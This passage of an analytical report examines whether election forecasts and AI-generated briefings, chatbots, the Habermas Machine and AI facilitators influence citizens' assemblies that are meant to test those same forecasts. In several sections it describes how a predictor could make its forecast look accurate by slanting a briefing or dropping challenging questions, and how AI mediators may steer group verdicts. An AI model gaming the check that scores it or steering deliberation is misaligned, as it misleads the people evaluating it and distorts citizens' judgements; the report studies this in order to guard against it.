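Forecasts can also affect who votes. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, examined whether this effect depends on how forecasters present their results. Election forecasters once mostly reported expected vote shares, but many now put the probability of winning first, which makes a narrow lead look much larger.

In their first study, 4,151 Americans saw a projection for an imaginary Senate race, given as a vote share, a win probability or both. In these projections, a vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. Respondents who read the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who read the win probability expected 64.6%. Some people seem to have confused the two measures, since 8.6% of those who saw only a win probability gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

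Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game. Players belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which they believed would improve their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them an invented vote share and win probability. Voting fell by 3.4% when the win probability was 20 points from 50% and by 6.9% when it was 40 points from 50%. The vote share had no detectable effect.

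A forecast that lowers turnout hurts the leading candidate only if it discourages that candidate's supporters more than the opponent's. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the result stays the same. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on which team was ahead. Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in this way in 2016, because the websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences and more Democrats than Republicans expected a decisive result. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the forecasts changed the outcome.

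The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the public argument that the study provoked in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the respondents were underconfident, not overconfident. One result supports him, since people who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning estimated the chance at only 70% on average. But the same group expected the candidate to win almost 65% of the vote. People can evidently underestimate the probability of a victory while overestimating its size.

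Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who had run similar experiments, also found that win probabilities made people expect larger margins. They found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. One *Projecting Confidence* author replied that little can be learned from stated intentions, since 93% of respondents in the paper's own survey said they would vote. Gelman accepted that win probabilities distort expectations about the margin but said he didn't know whether they could swing an election.

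Evidence from real elections is mixed too. In field experiments in 2010 and 2014, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, gave voters polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed beliefs about the race but had little or no effect on turnout, although Gerber and colleagues warn that the strength of this result depends on assumptions about how much beliefs changed. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, however, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that such messages did raise turnout. The largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But exit polls show late voters how others have already voted, and they leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast does.

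### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a public estimate of the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such a price can coordinate behaviour because everyone knows that others can see it too. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the market's probability that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Nechepurenko argues that donors, politicians and journalists then had to respond to the price as well, but doesn't claim that the market caused the panic in Biden's party.

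Nechepurenko expects a price change to have more influence if it lasts. The market's estimate of Trump's chance of winning rose by 11 points after the debate, but only 2 points of the increase remained four hours later. After the July attempt to assassinate Trump, it rose about as much and stayed there. The paper, which comes from a private company's research department, combines such patterns into an index of how credible a price change is. But part of the index relies on assumed values, and the paper doesn't measure whether any price affected votes. Nechepurenko thinks direct effects on voters are the exception and expects politicians, donors and the media to react much more strongly.

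Forecasts can influence prediction markets as well. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial vote counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that during the error the Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds briefly increased. Some traders may have misread the same counts independently. But if traders follow a published forecast, a market price that agrees with it isn't independent evidence that the forecast is right.

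### How much applies to an assembly

None of the experiments described here tested the effect of telling members of a deliberating group what their group was expected to conclude. Applying their results to citizens' assemblies therefore means extrapolating from voters and survey respondents who had not spent days studying an issue together.

The evidence on turnout is the least relevant to a citizens' assembly, because members have already agreed to attend and nearly all who stay to the end vote. Supporters of a popular option therefore can't cause its defeat by staying at home, though a forecast could still make itself wrong if members resented it and voted the other way.

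The policy experiment gives a rough idea of how much a forecast might change opinions. At an α of 0.14, showing the Shin-Kori panel GPT-6-sol's forecast of 44.2% would have reduced support for finishing the reactors from 59.2% to about 57%, and showing it DeepSeek-V4.1's forecast of 30.6% would have reduced support to about 55%. Even at the rate found for free trade, neither forecast would have reversed the majority. On this evidence, a published number alone would make a predictor look slightly more accurate than it is but would rarely change the verdict.

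Timing could change this estimate. Few members of the Korean panel were still undecided at the end, and undecided respondents were the most responsive to polls in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment. A forecast published before members have studied the issue should therefore influence more of them than one published just before the final vote. But weeks of study give members time to forget the number or find reasons to disagree with it.

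Having to give reasons should further limit a forecast's influence. A member can't easily persuade a table of ten people by citing a computer's forecast that they will agree, and where the final vote is private, nobody has to conform in public. But discussion doesn't necessarily protect people from this influence. In a survey experiment by Besco (2016), partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, and those who often talked to others about their vote were especially sensitive to the polls.

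A forecast of a considered verdict may also be more persuasive than an ordinary poll. A poll measures what people think now, perhaps with little knowledge of the issue, while the forecast predicts what people like the assembly's members will think after hearing the evidence. Members who treat majority opinion as a clue to the right answer have more reason to defer to such a forecast, at least if the predictor has a good record, but those who merely want to be on the winning side gain little from it in a private vote. Malhotra and Rothschild, writing for the political science site Good Authority, say they don't yet know which of these motives explains why polls change opinions.

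Because an assembly is small, each change of mind matters more and influence is harder to detect. In a group of 100 that needs 60% support to make a recommendation, two people who change their minds can reduce support from 61% to 59% and block the recommendation. But a study that compared only final votes would need about 9,800 people who saw the forecast and as many who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift. If a few assemblies saw a forecast and voted much as the developers had expected them to vote without it, that would be weak evidence that the forecast had no effect.

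A forecast can influence members who never see it. If politicians, donors and journalists react to forecasts more strongly than voters do, the people around an assembly may also react more strongly than its members. Organisers who read that an option has little chance might give it less time on the programme, and its advocates might not send their best speaker. The members would then hear a weaker case for the option.

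## AI-written information in trial citizens' assemblies

Assembly members who never see a forecast may still read something written by the model that made it. This is most likely to be the briefing material, because most members arrive knowing little about the issue and get their first facts and arguments from the briefing. Researchers have begun to test AI-written briefing material in a small British trial of ChatGPT and in assemblies in Finland and Germany. These trials document what the AI wrote and who checked it, but researchers have measured little of its effect on opinions. None of the trials also had the AI predict the verdict, so they can't show an AI influencing the assembly that is meant to check its forecast.

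### How organisers make and check a briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll usually start with a draft that explains the background and gives the main arguments for and against each option. An advisory group that includes experts and advocates from opposing sides points out missing arguments, misleading figures and loaded words, and the organisers revise the draft until each side accepts it as fair. South Korea's nuclear commission went further and let each side write its own chapter. Citizens' assemblies depend more on speakers. Ireland's assembly, for example, hears testimony from a diverse range of experts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

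People on opposing sides are good at this kind of checking because they look for different faults. A supporter of nuclear power will quickly notice if the best argument for it is missing, while a neutral editor may find the same text balanced. But the method protects only options that someone in the group supports. If neither side favours a third option, a one-sentence dismissal of it in the briefing can go unchallenged.

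How much a slanted briefing can change a verdict depends partly on when members make up their minds. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) describes a citizens' jury, a smaller version of an assembly, that considered an Australian environmental dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Queensland rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", people privately weighing an issue as they take in the evidence.

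One jury is weak evidence for a general rule. The information phase also came first, so jurors may have had less left to reconsider when they began their discussion. Juries normally hear witnesses in the information phase too, so the result doesn't show the effect of the written material alone. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about selection by lottery, mentions research with the opposite result, in which people who discussed the arguments changed their views more than people who only received them. The post warns that members who talk to each other no longer judge independently, so the group can magnify a faulty argument. That would make the briefing more important, since many of the arguments that members repeat to each other come from it.

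### How a briefing can carry a forecast

A text can push readers towards a forecast without containing one. Suppose an assembly is considering three ways to cut emissions from home heating: subsidies for heat pumps, a higher carbon tax, and a ban on new oil boilers. A model that expects members to prefer subsidies also writes the briefing. It could favour subsidies in four ways:

- Selection: the briefing gives four advantages of subsidies and one drawback, but two of each for the tax.
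- Order: subsidies come first, and the text compares the other options with them.
- Emphasis: the cost of the subsidies appears as a small share of public spending, while the cost of the tax appears in euros per household.
- Realism: the briefing calls subsidies a practical next step and warns that a ban would face strong opposition.

A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in such a briefing if every sentence were true, as could be the case. The remark about opposition is the closest to an explicit forecast, because it implies that other people will reject the ban. A member who likes the ban may then decide it isn't worth arguing for.

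A slant like this can arise by accident when the same error affects both the model's forecast and its briefing. If a model underestimates support for a policy because it has learned weak versions of the arguments in its favour, its briefing will probably contain those versions too. Members would then find the policy less convincing, and the verdict would move towards the mistaken forecast.

Two studies give some reason to expect a shared error to favour common opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI support for deliberation, warns that language models tend to amplify frequent patterns in their data and present associations as established facts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used contributions from 7,500 Americans to test AI summaries of public opinion, which tended to under-represent minority positions. A briefing covers arguments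 instead of a crowd's opinions, so the second result applies only indirectly. But if the same tendency affects briefings, the opinion that the model predicts is most common will also be covered most fully.

Organisers can't easily use a second AI for the checking. In the same study, the grades that off-the-shelf models gave the summaries correlated only weakly with those of human judges.

### The Bath test of ChatGPT

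Anna Mowbray, a former public policy student at the University of Bath, tested ChatGPT as a source of briefing material. In *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, she describes "interviewing" the chatbot on possible assembly topics and judging the quality of the answers herself. No assembly read the briefings, so the test provides no direct evidence of their effect on opinions.

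ChatGPT's briefings on assisted dying helpfully summarised the ethical and legal considerations, but they lacked case studies and personal testimony, which people often draw on when they deliberate. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever view the prompt expressed. When Mowbray asked for a conspiratorial account of 15-minute cities (neighbourhoods where daily needs are a short walk away), it produced a plausible one. An organiser's opinion could therefore enter a briefing through the wording of the prompt, even if the model had no leaning on the issue.

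Mowbray's most serious finding was that ChatGPT often cited papers, articles and websites that didn't exist, but the one example she published is wrong. When asked for sources on how a local area could reach net zero, ChatGPT listed the British government's *Net Zero Strategy*. Mowbray writes that there is no such document, although the government published it in October 2021. Her other examples may well be sound, but this one shows that a checker can also introduce errors. If an organiser had deleted the reference on her advice, members would have lost a real and highly relevant source.

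### The Finnish assembly on energy

The most thoroughly documented trial took place in Finland in January and February 2025, when researchers from the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute convened a citizens' assembly on household energy use. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) reports on it. The organisers invited 8,000 randomly chosen people, and 186 volunteered. According to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Assembly on Energy*, 54 took part. They met on six days, two of them online, to agree on a list of facts about Finland's energy system and policy recommendations for two ministries.

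The organisers used ChatGPT 4o at several stages.

| Stage | What ChatGPT did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing material | Summarised the government's climate plan | Researchers chose one version and added details |
| First meeting: the energy system | Condensed all the groups' questions for experts into nine | The host put the nine questions to the experts |
| Second meeting: flexible electricity use and climate measures | Nothing | Groups wrote and asked their own questions |
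| Third meeting: energy poverty | Condensed all the groups' questions into nine | Experts answered them |
| Third meeting: energy advice | Condensed each group's questions into two | Groups could only decide which of the two came first |
| List of facts | Condensed 27 draft claims into at most ten | Members edited the claims and voted for eight |
| Recommendations | Sorted more than 120 drafts by theme | Members merged and edited them and voted for 22 |

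ChatGPT wrote only one part of the briefing, the summary of the climate plan. The organisers asked for 700 to 1,000 words, but the first drafts had about 300 and covered topics rather haphazardly. After making the instructions more precise, the organisers got several versions of about 500 words, chose one, and added pictures and the timetable for the next plan. The other briefing texts came from the Finnish Environment Institute, the national energy regulator and Motiva, a state-owned company that promotes energy efficiency.

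Choosing among several drafts gave the researchers some control, but people who know a subject well may not notice what a summary leaves out, because they fill the gaps from memory. A faithful summary of a government plan also omits whatever the government omitted. Members who wanted something quite different from the plan would have had to find arguments for it elsewhere. To limit bias, the organisers gave ChatGPT only documents they had selected and texts participants had produced. Jäske and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that the model also drew on its training data.

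The AI's effect is easier to see in the questions to experts. In the first meeting, the condensed list left out questions that challenged the expert's main message, such as whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. It also left out questions that asked why. In the session on energy advice, ChatGPT gave almost every group the same questions. Participants complained that these were too general, and some called them "nice". In the second meeting, the groups wrote their own questions, and the experts told the organisers afterwards that they had been put in a difficult position.

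On a scale from 0 to 10, members rated the usefulness of the AI's questions at 7.9 in the first meeting and 4.4 in the third. They rated their own questions, used in the second, at 5.6. Jäske and colleagues suggest that broad, descriptive questions suited an introduction to the energy system but not the narrower topics that followed. The novelty of the AI may also have worn off. Because the topics and the use of AI changed together, the ratings can't separate these explanations.

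ChatGPT affected what members learned by condensing the questions, although it wrote no arguments. If nobody asks an expert to defend a claim, members hear the claim but not its weaknesses. A predictor that condensed the questions could bring the verdict closer to its forecast by dropping those most likely to change members' minds, and a review of the briefing for balance would not catch this.

The researchers measured opinions before and after the assembly. Agreement that Finland should speed up its move to renewable energy rose from 7.1 to 7.5 out of 10, and agreement that the state should not encourage households to use less energy fell from 3.2 to 2.5. No comparison group received the same programme without AI, so these changes combine the effects of the AI's summary, the other briefing texts, the experts and the discussions.

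One quiz result hints that the summary itself may have had little effect. Members took a short quiz before and after the assembly. Their average score on the only question that mentioned the climate plan by name was 0.83 out of 1 before and 0.80 after, a difference that chance could easily explain. But members can miss a detail in a text and still absorb its general attitude.

### The Wuppertal chatbot

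Researchers at the University of Wuppertal built a chatbot that members of citizens' assemblies can question at any time. The university's *Working for more political participation* (2025) gives two reasons for it. Some people don't dare to ask questions in front of an audience, and the way experts present their knowledge can affect members' attitudes as well as their understanding. The chatbot was meant to answer privately and in simple language. For each assembly, the researchers fill a database with basic facts and the different perspectives on the topic, and a language model uses this material to write its answers. They planned to try it in two cities in autumn 2025, with one assembly on public participation and another on energy cooperatives.

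*Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes the trial on participation, held in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. Members could consult the chatbot whenever they liked, and its database held the information that experts had given them. Blank observed the meetings, interviewed participants, and surveyed them before, during and after the process. The published abstract lists the chatbot's impact on deliberation among the research questions but reports no figures for it.

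Even good survey data would be hard to interpret, because members chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who asked it many questions may have been more interested in the topic or less sure of their opinions, so they might have changed their minds anyway.

The database limits what should appear in the chatbot's answers, but the model still determines which facts each answer includes and how they are worded. If a member asks whether citizens' panels are worth the money, the experts may have supplied evidence on both sides, and a four-sentence answer can't include all of it. The answers are also harder to check than a briefing. An advisory group can read a 70-page sourcebook before anyone else does, but it can't approve answers to questions members haven't asked yet. It could read the logs afterwards, but members would already have used the answers.

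### How strongly AI-written text can persuade

None of these trials isolated the effect of AI-written text on opinions, so the best figures come from experiments in which AI tries to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four such studies. AI systems changed attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. The third study included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In text-based dialogue, the canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), or about 12.8 points in total.

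That exceeds the 8.1-point difference that invented poll figures made in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model's arguments may influence an assembly at least as much as its published forecast.

A briefing should have a weaker effect than these conversations. The AI in the experiments promoted one position and could respond to each person's objections. A briefing presents several positions, is the same for everyone, and is reviewed by people who can remove slanted passages. Assembly members also hear from experts and each other before they vote, so they have many chances to discover arguments the briefing left out. The 12.8 points are therefore a poor estimate of a balanced briefing's effect.

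But a briefing has advantages over a canvasser. Every member receives it, usually before hearing anything else, and it comes from organisers they have reason to trust. People who talk to a canvasser know that someone wants to persuade them and can be on their guard. A private chatbot resembles the experiments even more closely, because it answers individual objections. However, the Wuppertal chatbot was built to inform, and its effect would depend on how one-sided its answers were.

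### Human-written briefings also frame the issue

Human authors also choose which arguments to include and which figures to put first. openDemocracy published a complaint about the briefing for one deliberative event, which combined regional policy, research, innovation, employment and energy into one spending area without giving separate figures. Members who wanted to spend more on research and less on regional policy could not have worked out what either cost. Organisers, and especially governments that pay for an assembly, may also have a preferred outcome. On this view, an AI-written briefing that opposing sides have checked could be fairer than an unchecked human-written one.

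This is a good reply to the claim that AI-written briefings are uniquely biased, but it doesn't show that an assembly's verdict can still test a predictor that wrote the briefing. Human authors don't normally have a forecast that will be scored against the verdict. Their framing can push the verdict in either direction, and there is usually no reason for it to push towards the forecast. Whether an AI briefing influences members legitimately is a separate question, which depends on more than who wrote it.

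Suppose, for example, that assemblies with an even-handed briefing would give a proposal 62% support, and that a model forecasts 50%. If human authors write slanted briefings, half of which raise support by 6 points and half of which lower it by 6, the verdicts are 68% and 56%. These are 18 and 6 points from the forecast, so the average distance is 12 points, the same as with even-handed briefings. If the model writes the briefings and they all lower support by 6 points, every verdict is 56%, only 6 points from the forecast. The briefings are equally slanted in both cases, but only the model's make its forecast look more accurate on average.

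A single assembly could mislead the developers whoever writes its briefing, since even a human-written one might happen to push the verdict towards the forecast. Holding more assemblies with different human authors would tend to cancel out such errors, but it would not cancel out the predictor's errors if the predictor wrote the briefings, because the same mistake would affect each one.

The argument is weaker if human authors share a bias. Experts who write for assemblies often have similar education and read the same reports, and language models learn from those reports too. If all the human authors in the example had lowered support by 6 points, the forecast would have looked as accurate in their assemblies as it did in those the predictor briefed. A human author may also use the predictor, or a model with similar training data, to prepare the text. The Finnish researchers chose and completed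 their summary themselves, but the selection of which parts of the climate plan to mention had already come from ChatGPT. Organisers who want a briefing to be independent of a predictor therefore need to ask its authors which AI tools they used as well as which side they are on.

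## The Habermas Machine, which predicts endorsement and then asks for it

An AI mediator can influence an assembly more directly than an AI-written briefing, because the mediator drafts the group's conclusion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system writes statements on behalf of a group, predicts which one the members would endorse, and then asks whether they do. Their answers can show how well it predicts endorsement, but not what the group would have concluded without the statement.

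### From private opinions to a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested the system in experiments with 5,734 British residents in total. Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, but never spoke to each other. Each communicated only with the machine, much as a human mediator might meet the parties to a dispute one at a time. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

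1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats the drafting and the election to produce several winners.
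5. The participants rate and rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. The participants privately criticise that statement. The system drafts and selects revised statements, the participants rank those, and finally they choose between the best original and the best revision.

The ranking model learned from the rankings of earlier participants, which the researchers split into pairs of statements. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the scores translate into probabilities through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

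probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting in which near-identical candidates don't split the vote. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the system that instead averaged how strongly each person was predicted to agree. People can gain influence over an average by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option, whereas a ranking gives everyone's vote the same weight.

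The machine therefore forecasts how people will rank texts, not what share of them will support a policy.

### Preference over human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

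Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but found no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison left out the criticism stage, which seems to be valuable. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so partly because they had put more effort into the revision, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants still preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

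### How opinions moved

Participants also stated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentage on one side and the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

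In a separate set of 75 groups, participants read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement didn't change. The machine's statements, or the process around them, therefore affected agreement in a way that reading other people's opinions did not. But the control groups, like the mediated ones, held no discussion, and they also had no criticism stage. Their results therefore don't show what verdict five people would reach if they talked the question through without seeing the machine's statements.

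The effect may not be specific to AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. Convergence seems to depend on people receiving a proposal they can accept. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' initial views. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

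Groups that initially disagreed moved towards the majority more often (29% to 32% of rounds) than towards the minority (20% to 26%). The researchers' text analysis suggests that this was not because the statements favoured the majority. They placed each opinion and each statement on a line between agreement and disagreement, then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions moved towards the majority even though the revised statements leaned towards the minority, so a text's slant is a poor guide to which way it will move its readers.

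### The virtual citizens' assembly

For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies, selected a group of 200 people that resembled the British population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions. They had no learning phase and heard no expert testimony, so any change in their opinions came from writing, reading the machine's statements and criticising them.

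Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five questions, though the evidence is strong only for the first two in the table.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

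Opinions on Brexit didn't move, but on asylum a clear minority grew by 12 points to a narrow majority of 51%. Every group used the machine, so nobody can tell how much of that rise would have happened without it. If the developers had forecast 51%, the assembly would have appeared to confirm their forecast exactly.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether political bias in the language model could explain the shifts. They found no significant relationship between the share of statements that leaned towards agreement and the share of a group's members who moved that way. This is some evidence against a simple bias, but the estimate was positive and imprecise (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so a moderate effect remains possible. The test also depends on differences in slant between groups, so it would have had little to detect if the machine had favoured one side equally in every group.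 Even a statement whose position is exactly in the middle can persuade through the reasons it gives.

### What endorsement validates

Researchers can test the ranking model by giving it a new person's opinion on a new question, recording its predicted ranking of several statements, and comparing this with the ranking the person then gives. The person never sees the prediction, so it can't influence their ranking. It doesn't matter if the statements change the person's mind, because the model is supposed to predict the person's reaction to them. Remesh, an online consultation platform, makes similar predictions. Its users vote on only some of each other's comments, and software infers the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%.

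The ranking step seems to raise endorsement. In Bakker and colleagues' experiments, participants agreed slightly less with statements from a version that skipped it, although training the drafting model on good examples made a larger difference. The same team writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the simulated election contributed most in the later system. A related system, Generative Social Choice, gives some reason for doubt. It writes several statements to represent different parts of a group and also uses predicted ratings to choose them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that its participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as the system's own.

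Participants only see statements that have already won a simulated election, so even an accurate ranking model can make mistakes that the endorsement figures don't reveal. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a group would reject a ban on new oil boilers. The group then never sees a statement proposing the ban and has no chance to endorse it. High endorsement of the statements people saw therefore doesn't show that they would have rejected the ones left out.

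People can also endorse a statement without agreeing on the policy. In Bakker and colleagues' study, when a question divided a group, every member still agreed at least somewhat with the same machine-written statement in 41% of rounds. In one of their randomly chosen examples, the statement changed the subject. Asked whether to lower speed limits, one participant said yes, another wanted lower limits in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The machine's statement called current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement and public education, although nobody had called for public education. It didn't propose lowering any limits, even though two of the three participants wanted at least some lowered.

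Several different statements might win the same group's approval. For a group divided over the voting age, the machine could propose letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections first, or keeping the age at 18 and teaching more politics in schools. If four of five members would accept either one, the machine's choice between them could decide the group's conclusion, and a correct prediction of four endorsements wouldn't show which conclusion the group would have reached by itself.

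Tessler and colleagues accept part of this, writing that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair or because it describes their disagreement accurately. They present common ground as a starting point for later decisions. Some critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, so a system that optimises for consensus may conflict with the theory that inspired the system. The paper concludes from this and other critiques that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of good deliberation, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

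Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it, so every poll, assembly or AI summary is only one reasonable representation. If they are right, the verdict an assembly reaches without seeing the forecast isn't the group's true will either, though a forecast of that verdict can still be right or wrong. Revel and Pénigaud themselves worry that people will mistake the output of such systems for the public's judgement and treat it as binding.

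### The developers' assessment in 2026

In the Knight essay, Tessler and several colleagues discuss whether AI mediation could ease what James Fishkin, the inventor of deliberative polling, calls a trilemma, the difficulty of combining mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation. Their main arguments for the machine are that it writes a statement in seconds and that it might work for groups far too large for a human mediator. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, combine the tables into ten clusters, and then combine the clusters.

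Residents could inspect the statements at each level, so the process would be more transparent than a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But from the second level on, the machine would work from statements it had written or selected itself. An idea that its ranking model ranked too low at the tables would have little chance of reappearing at later levels.

The essay says that no model is likely to predict people's preferences perfectly, and that errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or belong to groups that are rare in the training data. Their votes in the simulated election would then count equally but represent them less well. Larger groups might also receive statements so bland that everyone can accept them. Participants could misstate their opinions to sway the result, and nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended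 on the outcome.

The essay responds to the concern about influence with three points: participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, the tests for biased statements found no relationship with changes of opinion, and the system's outputs are proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject. The first point is the weakest, since a well-worded compromise can change someone's mind without feeling like pressure. The right to reject a proposal does protect people, but it works better against statements they dislike than against attractive ones that leave something out.

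The team also suggests showing participants the rankings that the model predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This would give people more control over how the machine represents them, but it would also turn the prediction into a published forecast. Someone with no strong preference between two statements may accept the order on the screen, so the absence of a correction would be weak evidence that the model is accurate. To measure accuracy, developers would have to collect people's own rankings before showing them the predictions.

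### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

A newer experiment used AI only to prepare people for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot, instructed to stay neutral, that helped them state their view, separate facts from assumptions, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

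Unlike the virtual citizens' assembly, this design included groups that held the same discussion without any contact with the AI. The table shows the average changes in support for the policy, in points on a seven-point scale. The last row shows how much the distance between a group's two most extreme opinions shrank during the discussion.

| | AI-guided reflection | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
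|---|---|---|---|
| Individual change, whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Individual change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Narrowing of the range within groups | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot made people reconsider earlier, but by the end their views had changed no more than anyone else's. The average direction of change was also similar across the three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The similar direction matters to that conclusion because views could have changed by the same amount in different directions. The chatbot was designed to ask questions, so the result is less reassuring about systems that propose answers, or about AI facilitators that stay for the discussion, some of which have changed how groups divided real charity money.

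Opinions within groups converged most after the AI-guided reflection. The range of opinions narrowed significantly in all three conditions, but that alone doesn't establish that the conditions differed from each other. The measurement also started after the reflection, when opinions in the AI condition had already moved more than in the other two.

If the difference is real, it could affect a verdict even when average opinion is the same. Suppose three people would end a discussion at 2, 5 and 5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, so that two of them support the policy. If they converge on their average instead, all three end at 4 and nobody supports it. A developer who looked only at average opinion would find no influence, even though the policy had lost its majority.

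Li and colleagues mainly found that discussions were better after the AI-guided reflection, particularly in how developed the arguments were. Here too, an AI helped to measure something it had influenced, because the language model that graded the discussions, Gemma 4, had also talked to the participants beforehand. It may have given higher grades to a style of argument that its own questions encouraged. Its grades agreed well with those of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with human checks of 108 messages. That makes a serious distortion less likely, but Gemini also comes from Google and may share some of Gemma's biases.

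## AI facilitators that shifted real charity allocations

An AI facilitator joins a group's discussion to summarise, ask questions and invite quiet members to speak. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it doesn't write the group's conclusion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found signs of steering, a systematic shift in what groups decide, even in this seemingly less intrusive role. The groups with a facilitator agreed no more closely and were no more satisfied than groups without one.

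### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

The experiment had 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. They met online in groups of three and knew each other only by animal names such as Lion or Goose. Each group considered all nine charities over three rounds, three per round. In each round, members privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately made a final division. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the final divisions, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

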